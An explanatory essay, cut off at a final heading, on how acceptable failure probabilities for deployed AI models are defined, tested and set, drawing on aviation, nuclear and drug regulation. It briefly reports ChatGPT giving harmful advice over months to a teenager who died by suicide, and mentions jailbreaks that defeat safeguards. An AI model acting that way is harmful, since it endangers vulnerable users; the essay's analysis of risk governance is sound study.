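# Who Should Set the Acceptable Failure Probability for a Deployed AI Model

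## What an acceptable failure probability is

An acceptable failure probability is the highest chance of a defined harmful event that the people responsible for a product will tolerate when they put it into use. Regulators of dangerous technologies have worked with such numbers for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where the probability of a fault that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. By contrast, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reviewed the main regulatory frameworks for AI in the European Union, China and the United States and found none that states in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable. Every model release still involves that judgement, and today the company releasing the model mostly makes it.

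### Five choices inside one release decision

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a general-purpose AI model and expects people to hold 200,000 conversations a day with it about medicines. During development, the model occasionally recommended a dose large enough to put someone in hospital. A committee at the company must settle five things before it can decide whether the model is "safe enough" to release.

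An acceptable failure probability requires a definition of failure, which should specify a harmful event that the model causes or enables and how severe it is. The committee could count every answer that names a dangerous dose, or only the cases in which somebody takes the dose and needs treatment. The narrower definition produces a far smaller probability for the same model. The committee counts dangerous answers because they can be observed in a test.

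A failure probability also depends on the exposure unit it is counted over, such as a conversation, a task, a year or a whole deployment. A model that fails in one of every 10,000 conversations and has 200,000 conversations a day will fail about 20 times a day and 7,300 times a year. Its probability of failing at least once is therefore 0.01% over a conversation but almost 100% over a year. The committee chooses the conversation as its unit.

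The committee now needs to set a limit, which is the highest failure probability it will allow, stated as an absolute figure. It picks 1 failure in 10,000 conversations. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of limit a "risk threshold", which typically combines the likelihood of a harm with its size.

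The committee could instead have compared the model with what people would use without it. Suppose they would ring a pharmacists' advice line that gives a dangerous dose in 2 of every 10,000 calls. That rate is the baseline, and the margin is how much worse than the baseline a new system may be and still be accepted. With a margin of 1 in 10,000, the committee would accept any model that fails in fewer than 3 of 10,000 conversations. A model that fails in 2.5 of 10,000 would therefore satisfy the margin but exceed the limit.

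Medicines regulators check a margin with a non-inferiority test, which accepts a new option only if the data rule out its being worse than the baseline by more than the margin. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a company that compares a new drug with an established one to show that the new drug works fixes the margin before the trial begins. A smaller margin requires a larger trial.

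The fourth choice is the significance level, which is the largest chance the test allows of passing a model whose true failure rate is at or beyond the limit or margin. The committee has to choose one because it will only see a sample of test conversations, never the true failure rate, and a bad model can do well on a sample by chance. The committee chooses 5 percent. The FDA generally uses 2.5 percent for non-inferiority trials.

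The last thing to settle is the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the testing budget runs out after 5,000 conversations without a failure. The 95 percent upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the data have not ruled out at that level of confidence, is then about 6 in 10,000. The model's true failure rate may be far below the limit or nearly six times the limit. The developer cannot release the model if it has to prove that the model meets the limit, but it can if an objector has to prove that the model exceeds it.

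In drug trials, the design of the test determines the burden of proof. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the data must overturn, is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin. In one of the FDA's illustrations, the best estimate is that the two drugs perform equally well, but the new drug still fails because the uncertainty around that estimate extends past the margin.

With all five choices made, the committee can build a pre-deployment gate, which allows a model's release only if stated evidence meets a stated standard. Its gate requires 30,000 test conversations with no dangerous dose. That number follows from the other choices, because a model that fails at a rate of exactly one in 10,000 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones and that one failure does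 not make another more likely.

### Two ways to be wrong

The company also has a safeguard, a filter that screens answers before users see them. Without it, the model gives a dangerous dose in 1 of 10,000 conversations, right at the limit. If the filter works as designed, it stops nine in ten of those answers, and the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) is 1 in 100,000. If the filter does nothing, the risk stays at 1 in 10,000. The committee doesn't know which is true, so it could release an unsafe model or hold back a safe one.

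The table gives the chance of each outcome under two versions of the gate. The strict version allows no failures in 30,000 test conversations, and the lenient version allows one.

| | The test passes the model | The test holds the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Filter does nothing: true rate 1 in 10,000, at the limit | Unsafe release: 5% strict, 20% lenient | Right decision: 95% strict, 80% lenient |
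| Filter works: true rate 1 in 100,000 | Right decision: 74% strict, 96% lenient | Safe model held back: 26% strict, 4% lenient |

The lower left cell gives the power of the test, which is the chance that it passes a model that is safe enough. Under the strict gate the power is 74 percent, so the test rejects such a model about one time in four. Allowing a single failure raises the power to 96 percent but quadruples the chance of an unsafe release. Power also depends on how safe the model is. The strict gate passes a model that fails once in 50,000 conversations only 55 percent of the time, even though that failure rate is a fifth of the limit.

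More testing can make both mistakes less likely. With 63,000 test conversations and two permitted failures, the chance of an unsafe release is still 5 percent, but the power rises to 97 percent. However, somebody has to pay for twice as many conversations and wait for the results. Levy and Perl see it as an advantage of fixing a limit in advance that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size before testing, so everyone can see how much evidence is required. If the amount of testing is fixed, moving the pass mark makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, so the choice between 5 and 20 percent is partly a judgement about which mistake is worse.

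In factory inspection, the risk of accepting a bad batch is called the consumer's risk, and the risk of rejecting a good one is called the producer's risk. The names fit AI poorly, because the producer is not the only one who loses when a good model is withheld. People who would have asked it about a dose will ask someone else, or guess. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out when this matters. Suppose that an AI system fails in 3 of 100 tasks and that the people who would replace it fail in 1 of 100. Withdrawing the system prevents two failures per 100 tasks. If the loss from handing each task to a person exceeds 2 percent of the harm done by one failure, withdrawal does more harm than it prevents. A regulator who counts only the system's failures will favour withdrawal however large that loss is. The calculation is elementary and treats all failures as equally bad.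 If a failure could kill thousands, almost no loss from delay would justify keeping the system in use.

### Why the limit cannot be zero

No test can show that a model will never recommend a dangerous dose, which is one difficulty with making that a condition of release. After *n* test conversations with no failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is the significance level. This bound falls as *n* grows but never reaches zero. Even three million clean conversations, a hundred times as many as in the committee's test, would not rule out a failure rate of about one in a million, or 73 dangerous doses a year at the expected traffic.

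The arithmetic also works only if the testers know what to test. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the classical methods of risk assessment, developed for nuclear plants and aircraft, require engineers to identify and specify in advance the ways a system may fail. Engineers can't do this for a language model in open-ended use, because people will ask about drug combinations, use languages and have purposes that no tester thought of. According to deVadoss, if testing misses some share of the real uses, the worst-case loss from deciding without full knowledge is at least half that share, however precise the tests are for the other uses.

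Older industries stopped aiming for a zero probability of failure long ago, and official definitions of safety reflect this. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international product standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It says that reading "safe" as protected from all hazards is a misunderstanding, and it advises against the word where it adds nothing, recommending "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary framework for AI, warns that organisations that try to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources, because some incidents will happen whatever they do.

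The only sure way to prevent every failure of a model is not to release it, so a limit of zero amounts to a ban, which is sometimes appropriate. Jackson and colleagues trace one approach to AI risk to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable at any level. But a company banned from releasing a model that can help build a biological weapon still has to decide how sure it must be that its model cannot do this. Koessler and colleagues describe a release decision as one in which a company might be accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires such a weapon with the model's help.

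### Why measurement cannot supply the number

Suppose that the committee had a perfect test and knew that its model fails exactly once in 20,000 conversations. It still would not know whether that is too often. Levy and Perl compare choosing an acceptable failure rate to setting a speed limit. Some accidents still happen below the limit, and society has accepted them, mostly without saying so, in exchange for getting around. They conclude that the acceptable rate is a normative decision, which someone must make publicly and before testing starts. A developer cannot determine it from the system's behaviour. ISO/IEC likewise define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and they expect standard-writers to revisit that level as technology makes improvements affordable.

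Cost-benefit analysis still depends on values, even though people can try to measure costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues name three trade-offs it has to resolve: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Each requires a value judgement that data can inform but not replace, such as what a life is worth or how much caution people owe to future generations.

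Whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that it also matters who faces the danger and who profits from it. Exposing oneself to a hazard to get rich differs from exposing somebody else to it, even when the expected harm is the same. In the invented case, an adult who asks about her own tablets takes a risk for her own convenience. When a father asks on his child's behalf, the child bears the same risk without having chosen it. The company earns money from both conversations.

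Defining acceptable failure by comparison with a baseline, such as "no worse than a pharmacist", still requires someone to choose which pharmacist and what margin to allow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that AI developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has decades of experience with such margins, requires each one to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds and holds that no single rule can cover every clinical situation.

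### Five choices, and possibly several deciders

In the invented case, one committee working for the company that wanted to sell the model made all five choices, but the choices don't require that arrangement. Determining which doses are dangerous takes a pharmacologist. Counting the exposure takes usage records, which the company holds. The limit or margin matters most to the people who will live with the failures. A statistician can work out how a 5 percent significance level affects the table above, but has no special authority to say which mistake is worse. The burden of proof is the kind of rule that legislatures and courts write.

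Some proposals already divide the work. In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure rate, regulators and developers together define the range of inputs the test must cover, and the developer runs a test that outsiders can repeat. deVadoss goes further and treats the description of normal use as a choice that needs oversight. Say a model gives dangerous answers only about heart drugs, where it fails once in 1,000 conversations, and heart drugs make up a tenth of the traffic. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A company that declares heart drugs to be a twentieth of the traffic, and tests accordingly, halves its measured rate without changing the model.

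The clearest reason to take some of the choices away from developers is their self-interest. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists conflicts of interest as one difficulty in setting thresholds, since companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define limits for AI too, and observe that companies now settle the underlying value questions implicitly each time they release a model. But they also note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. This makes simply handing the choices to regulators unattractive. The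 same body therefore need not make all five choices involved in setting the acceptable failure probability.

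## Defining the failure and counting the exposure

The committee in the medicines example set its limit at 1 failure in 10,000 conversations. That limit is meaningful only if two people who read the same transcript would agree on whether it contains a failure, and if conversations are a sensible unit to count. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet for a wrong dose, but much harder for psychological harm or a catastrophe that has never happened.

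### Writing a definition that testers can apply

A workable definition of failure specifies the event, its severity, who suffers the harm, and whether misuse counts. The committee could define a failure as the model stating a dose of a named medicine that at least two of three pharmacologists judge would probably put the patient in hospital. The event is a stated dose, which testers can look for in a transcript, and the severity is hospital treatment. "The patient" includes people other than the user, such as a child whose father is typing, for whom an ordinary adult dose may be dangerous. But the definition misses a user who wants to poison a relative and asks how much it would take. A correct answer contains no dosing error and still enables the harm, so the committee needs a second definition if it wants to count misuse.

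How much misuse to count is a choice. Koessler and colleagues start from the "but for" test that lawyers use for causation, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Since a widely used model contributes slightly to a vast number of events, they suggest that a limit could cover direct effects only. Harm to users and harm that malicious users do to others would count, but harm to workers displaced by AI would not. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

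If misuse counts as failure, the chance of failure depends on how many times a person tries. If a model gives in to 1 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers use "attack success rate" for both the single-attempt and the repeated-attempt figure. They liken comparing the two to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A developer that counts misuse therefore has to fix the number of attempts for its failure rate to be meaningful.

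Psychological harm is harder to define because it happens in a person's mind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for replies that could distort a user's view of reality, and graded the risk from none to severe. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected was mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot was severe. They found severe cases in 0.076 percent of conversations. These conversations could do harm, but transcripts rarely show whether they did, since people who act on bad advice may never return to report it. A language model did the grading, and over 95 percent of its grades fell within one level of a human's. That may be accurate enough for a survey of trends, but it may not be for enforcing a limit on severe failures, because an error of one level can move a case between moderate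 and severe.

When a severity class is vague, graders disagree about what belongs in it. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. When failures are rare, even a low rate of grading error can produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous and graders always catch it, but they also flag 1 harmless answer in 1,000. They will report about 11 failures in 10,000 answers, eleven times the true rate.

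Classes for very large harms have the same weakness. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks on a five-step scale. The top class, "catastrophic", began above a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society such as global democratic collapse. The researchers concede that these harms may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the boundaries could move a risk across the 10 percent line they used for comparison. Their short description of the scale ends the class below "catastrophic" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no class.

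### Choosing the exposure unit

Even a failure rate of one in ten million conversations produces 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year, on a service with a billion conversations a day. That is a realistic scale. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives that figure for the company's users. Madhyamam's *ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion prompts daily* reports that volume when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, although one conversation can contain many prompts.

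At the same rate, a single user who has three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, faces a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 9,000. If the failure were a death, that risk would be just above the 1 in 10,000 a year that UK nuclear regulators call unacceptable for a member of the public. Yet the committee's test of 30,000 conversations would almost certainly find no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can answer safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

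The best exposure unit depends on how the harm arises. Aviation regulators count by the flight-hour and nuclear regulators by the reactor-year. For dosing errors, the conversation is a good unit because each new question could produce a wrong answer. For biological weapons, a year of deployment makes more sense, because one group that gets enough help could cause the whole harm, however many million other chats are harmless. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months because it fits the business cycle, but they note that developing such a weapon may take several years, in which case the attack would fall outside the count. A regulator could avoid this by counting help that the model gives during the year, even if the attack comes later.

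Several units are usually defensible, so a company can pick the one that makes its model look best. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI published both figures together, but a company that published only the per-message figure would make the same problem look seven times smaller. Both figures measure how often the situation arises, not how often the model handles it badly.

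Adding harmless traffic has a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. If many more programmers join the service, its overall failure rate falls even though no user is safer. Outsiders can detect this by looking for a falling rate with a steady number of failures, but only if the company publishes both.

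### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Some harms happen over many conversations rather than in a single one. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Some of those replies would fail a test on their own, but a tester who counts by conversation would record separate failures and miss that one person received them all.

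In other cases, every conversation would pass if judged on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who reveal a harmful intention in one chat and make an innocent-looking request in another. The company now gives the model short notes on earlier warning signs. In its own tests on hard cases, safe responses improved by 52 percent where the danger was to others and by 39 percent where it was to the user. Improvements of that size suggest that the model had been failing partly because it lacked information that no single conversation contained.

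A company with this problem may have a low failure rate per conversation and still get serious complaints from people who have used the service for months. The obvious remedy is to count failures per user per month, but that requires linking each person's conversations, which reduces their privacy. Sharma and colleagues studied single transcripts because of this privacy concern, although they expected repeated distortions to compound.

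### Adding up developers and years

A limit that looks strict for one company can allow a high risk across an industry. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 percent yearly chance of causing the same kind of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes such a catastrophe is 9.6 percent in the first year (1 − 0.99^10) and 63 percent over ten years (1 − 0.99^100).

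| Yearly chance that each developer accepts | Chance of at least one catastrophe from ten developers in one year | The same over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To keep the total risk at 1 percent over a decade, each of ten developers would have to stay at 1 in 10,000 a year. The expert panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted put the total far higher, at a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if organisations take no further measures. That figure summarises beliefs rather than a measured frequency. Spread evenly over ten developers, it is about 0.5 percent per developer per year, so the total could reach that level without any company accepting a risk that sounds reckless.

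The risks may well not be independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, lists causes of failure that could affect many companies at once, including a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that works on every model and a flaw in a protocol that nearly all AI agents use. Shared causes make failures more likely to happen together, which lowers the chance of at least one in a given year. If all ten developers always failed together, that chance would be 1 percent instead of 9.6 percent, but a bad year would bring ten catastrophes. The paper also warns of harm from interactions between different businesses' agents, which a developer that studies only its own model could leave out of its estimate.

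Risks within one product also add up. US space regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. AI developers mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues found that their rules for the total are often missing or only implied. Adding risks can also mislead, because categories overlap. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

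No developer can limit the industry's total, since each controls only its own share. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a coordinator for the whole sector, modeled on bank regulation. The coordinator would score each model by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how many users and systems it can affect. The score would help determine the safety buffers the model needs. This could help divide up a total but cannot set one, because the paper measures reach relative to the most widely deployed model. If every model doubled its users, the scores for reach would stay the same while twice as many people were at risk.

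Whoever sets the total needs authority over every developer whose model could cause the harm, and must decide whether an eleventh developer's share comes out of the first ten developers' shares. A national regulator could do this for failures that stay within its borders, such as bad medical advice. For cyberattacks or pandemics, Koessler and colleagues think a limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because the companies sell everywhere. Governments would then have to agree on the total.

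### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

Most developers of advanced models use capability thresholds instead of stating a probability of catastrophe. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can explain clearly how to make a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A developer can test for that ability directly, but the probability of an attack also depends on people the developer knows little about.

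Koessler and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper that limits on risk should inform capability thresholds, which then guide decisions. In their proposal, a company or regulator would first set the limit, then build a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and finally work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

In an invented example, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model enables a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts expect five groups a year to seek the model's help. Without safeguards, the risk reaches the limit when the model adds 1 in 50,000 to each group's chance of success, so that increase becomes the capability threshold. If safeguards reliably stop nine groups in ten, the developer can release a model that adds as much as 1 in 5,000. Biologists still have to judge which test results correspond to that much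 help, and this is probably the least reliable step.

Koessler and colleagues prefer this route to comparing risk estimates directly with a limit because there are few past incidents on which to base those estimates, and test results are much less uncertain. For the same reason, they want the limit to inform the capability threshold without determining it. A company could keep a threshold that is too lax by its own estimate, arguing that the capability has large benefits or that the estimate is poor. This is a reasonable response to bad estimates, but it leaves companies some of the discretion that a limit should remove. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor for each stage of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing the agent, to make it harder for companies to produce conveniently low estimates.

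A capability threshold loses much of its meaning if it isn't based on a limit. Ziosi and colleagues argue that it then mainly captures whether a harm is possible, and often neglects outside conditions such as the number and skill of attackers. If fifty groups sought help in the example above instead of five, the risk would rise tenfold, but tests of the model would give the same results. They add that safeguards also become harder to justify and calibrate. The invented developer knows that stopping nine groups in ten is enough for a given model, but without a limit it could not tell whether it needed to stop nine in ten or 99 in 100. Even with a limit, capability thresholds suit some risks poorly, such as violations of fundamental rights, because a model's performance on tests does not reveal them.

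A capability threshold can be as vague as a severity class. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company that planned to check its models' accuracy on public biology tests but did not state what accuracy would be concerning. Outsiders can check for this problem before testing starts by asking the developer which score would trigger safeguards. If the developer has no answer, it will choose the threshold after seeing the result.

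## Setting an absolute limit on risk

The developer's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year in the biological weapons example was made up for illustration, but regulators of older technologies have had to find figures they could defend. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, while companies have to show that their products meet it. The agencies set their numbers in very different ways, some of which depend on a long record of accidents that advanced AI lacks.

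### One in a billion flight hours

British regulators derived the aviation limit from work they did in the 1960s, when they had to decide how safe Concorde should be. Their reasoning, which appears in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft manufacturers, had three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10 percent of those accidents, or one in every ten million hours. The regulators decided that the systems of a new design should cause no more than that.
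3. Nobody could check an aircraft against this total without analysing all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and they gave each an equal share. One in ten million divided by 100 is one in a billion.

Only the first two figures had any basis in experience, and the 10 percent was a rough estimate. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the European counterpart of the American guide, calls the 100 failure conditions an arbitrary assumption. The regulators themselves made the value judgement in the second step, when they accepted the past rate of system-related accidents as good enough for new aircraft. Making that judgement was part of their job of certifying aircraft.

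The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with 300 of them could meet the limit for every one and still have three times the intended total risk. The permitted probability is 100 times higher at each step down in severity, from catastrophic to hazardous to major to minor.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the figures because it considers the safety of the resulting aircraft acceptable. It also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the fault, and a manufacturer cannot rely on a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can occur. The binding regulation requires only that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable". The one-in-a-billion figure is in non-binding guidance, and a result up to three times higher can still pass.

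### Limits based on the other risks people face

Britain's risk limits for nuclear power came out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to the document HSE then published, he thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion.

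HSE divided risks into three bands according to a person's yearly chance of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

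The upper limit for workers was close to the risk in the most dangerous occupations of the time. HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter, which put it near the average chance of dying in a road accident. A risk of one in a million was tiny compared with other everyday risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the bands beyond nuclear power, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

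The middle band matters most in practice. Behrens and Özcan note that British nuclear regulators judge each plant individually and rely less on numerical thresholds than American regulators do.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as fractions of other risks. In a 1986 policy statement, after several years of public consultation, it set the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the limit on added risk was about 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The commissioners judged that additions this small would not be significant, but no calculation leads to 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

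Engineers cannot observe deaths from accidents that have not happened, so they use the frequency of reactor core damage as a more measurable proxy. Behrens and Özcan give the American threshold as 1 in 10,000 reactor-years and the French one as 1 in 100,000. These thresholds resemble AI developers' capability thresholds, except that nuclear engineers have detailed models linking core damage to deaths.

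The British figures are now under review. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton recommended in November 2025 that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The taskforce also proposed replacing the "grossly disproportionate" test with a simple proportionality test, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. That change would keep the bands but require less spending on safety within the middle one.

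The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, but it has been slow to act on them. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that only 10 had progressed significantly and that some clarifications, including new risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator is separately revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety, and expected to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

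In July 2026, the US NRC proposed dropping the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* that the maximum doses would stay the same. The 1986 goals are in a separate policy statement, so dropping the rule would not by itself change them.

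In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, the radiation physicist Emily Caffrey told Brumfiel (2026) that the rule had forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures and that "reasonable" was ambiguous. But without the rule, companies would have less reason to reduce exposures already below the limit, and the choice of limit would matter more.

### How one in a million became a convention

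American chemical regulators adopted the "one in a million" risk limit because the FDA needed to decide how small a trace of a carcinogen it could ignore. The Delaney clause, a 1958 law, banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In 1962 Congress made an exception for drugs given to livestock, provided that inspectors found no residue in the meat. But as chemists improved their instruments, they could detect smaller traces, so the "no residue" requirement became stricter every year.

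In 1973 the FDA proposed a limit of 1 in 100 million on a person's lifetime risk of cancer from the residue. Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had suggested this figure in 1961 as a definition of "virtual safety", while conceding that other arbitrary definitions were possible. Critics objected that the limit was too strict to be workable. In 1977 the FDA chose 1 in a million instead. It reasoned that Congress had meant to allow these drugs, so the limit should be as high as possible without significantly increasing cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency later used the same figure as a reference point for other chemicals.

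The agency therefore based the hundredfold change on its view of what was practical and what Congress wanted, without new evidence about how much risk people would accept. The convention is also stricter than the British bands by more than the figures suggest, because it limits risk over a lifetime, while the bands are annual. Spread over 70 years, it comes to about 1 in 70 million a year, one-seventieth of the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

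In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted concentration from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and demanded the lowest level that industry could achieve. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the justices, held that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk and that the agency had to show a significant risk before it could act.

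Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour to be significant. He left the agency to decide where between these two risks, a factor of a million apart, a risk becomes significant. The agency has since treated one in a thousand over a working life as significant. The ruling interprets one workplace law and would not bind an AI regulator, but it shows that the wording of a statute can limit how strict a regulator may be.

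### Inferring a limit from risks people already take

The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a more general method in 1969. He reasoned that society had found an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of older technologies by trial and error, so accident statistics would reveal that balance. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefit of activities such as driving, flying and skiing. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they chose them than when others imposed them, and the risk they accepted rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

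Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease, which is about one death per million hours of life. The International Federation of Airworthiness similarly justifies aviation's starting point of one fatal accident per million flight hours. A 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, so an hour of flying at that accident rate is roughly as dangerous as an average hour of that life.

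In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's reasoning by asking 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how safe each should be. The participants thought many were too dangerous, which contradicts the idea that people find existing risks acceptable.

In the 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people choose between options, each with risks and benefits, and never accept a risk in isolation. Someone may drive to work because there is no bus. If a bus service starts, the risk of driving may no longer be worth accepting, even though the accident rate is the same.

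This objection is especially strong for AI. More than a billion people use AI assistants, and by Starr's reasoning they have accepted the risks. But their behaviour shows at most that they would rather have an assistant than not, given what they know. It doesn't show that people who never use one accept the risk of dying in a pandemic that it helped to cause. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests both inferring preferences from behaviour and surveying the people affected as starting points for AI. Surveys seem better for catastrophes, since nobody has yet had a chance to reveal a preference about them.

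### Weighing costs and benefits instead

In cost-benefit analysis, a company or regulator adds precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Whatever risk is left counts as acceptable, so there is no fixed limit.

In the medicines example, suppose an extra filter costs $10 million a year and prevents two deaths a year. US transport regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the filter is worth about $26 million a year and the company should add it. A second filter costs the same but prevents only one death every ten years. It is worth about $1.3 million a year, so the company should leave it out, even if the remaining risk is above 1 in a million.

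Comparing costs and benefits directs money to where it saves the most lives, and it can count the benefits people lose when a product is withheld. Its main weakness is that it can leave a few people in great danger because protecting them is expensive. The British bands address this by setting a limit that nobody's risk may normally exceed and comparing costs and benefits only below that limit.

The harms and benefits of AI are both hard to estimate. Caputo and colleagues point out that the benefits, such as a model's contribution to a future cancer treatment, are spread thinly and difficult to trace to one system. They recommend concentrating on harms until researchers can measure benefits better.

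Cost-benefit analysis is also difficult when harms are rare and enormous. If each death is valued at $13 million, a catastrophe that kills a million people would be a $13 trillion loss. A precaution that eliminates a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of that catastrophe is worth $1.3 billion a year, but if the risk is 1 in a million, the precaution is worth only $13 million a year. Experts could easily disagree about the risk by this factor of 100, and the analysis would then support almost any decision.

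### Numbers proposed for frontier AI

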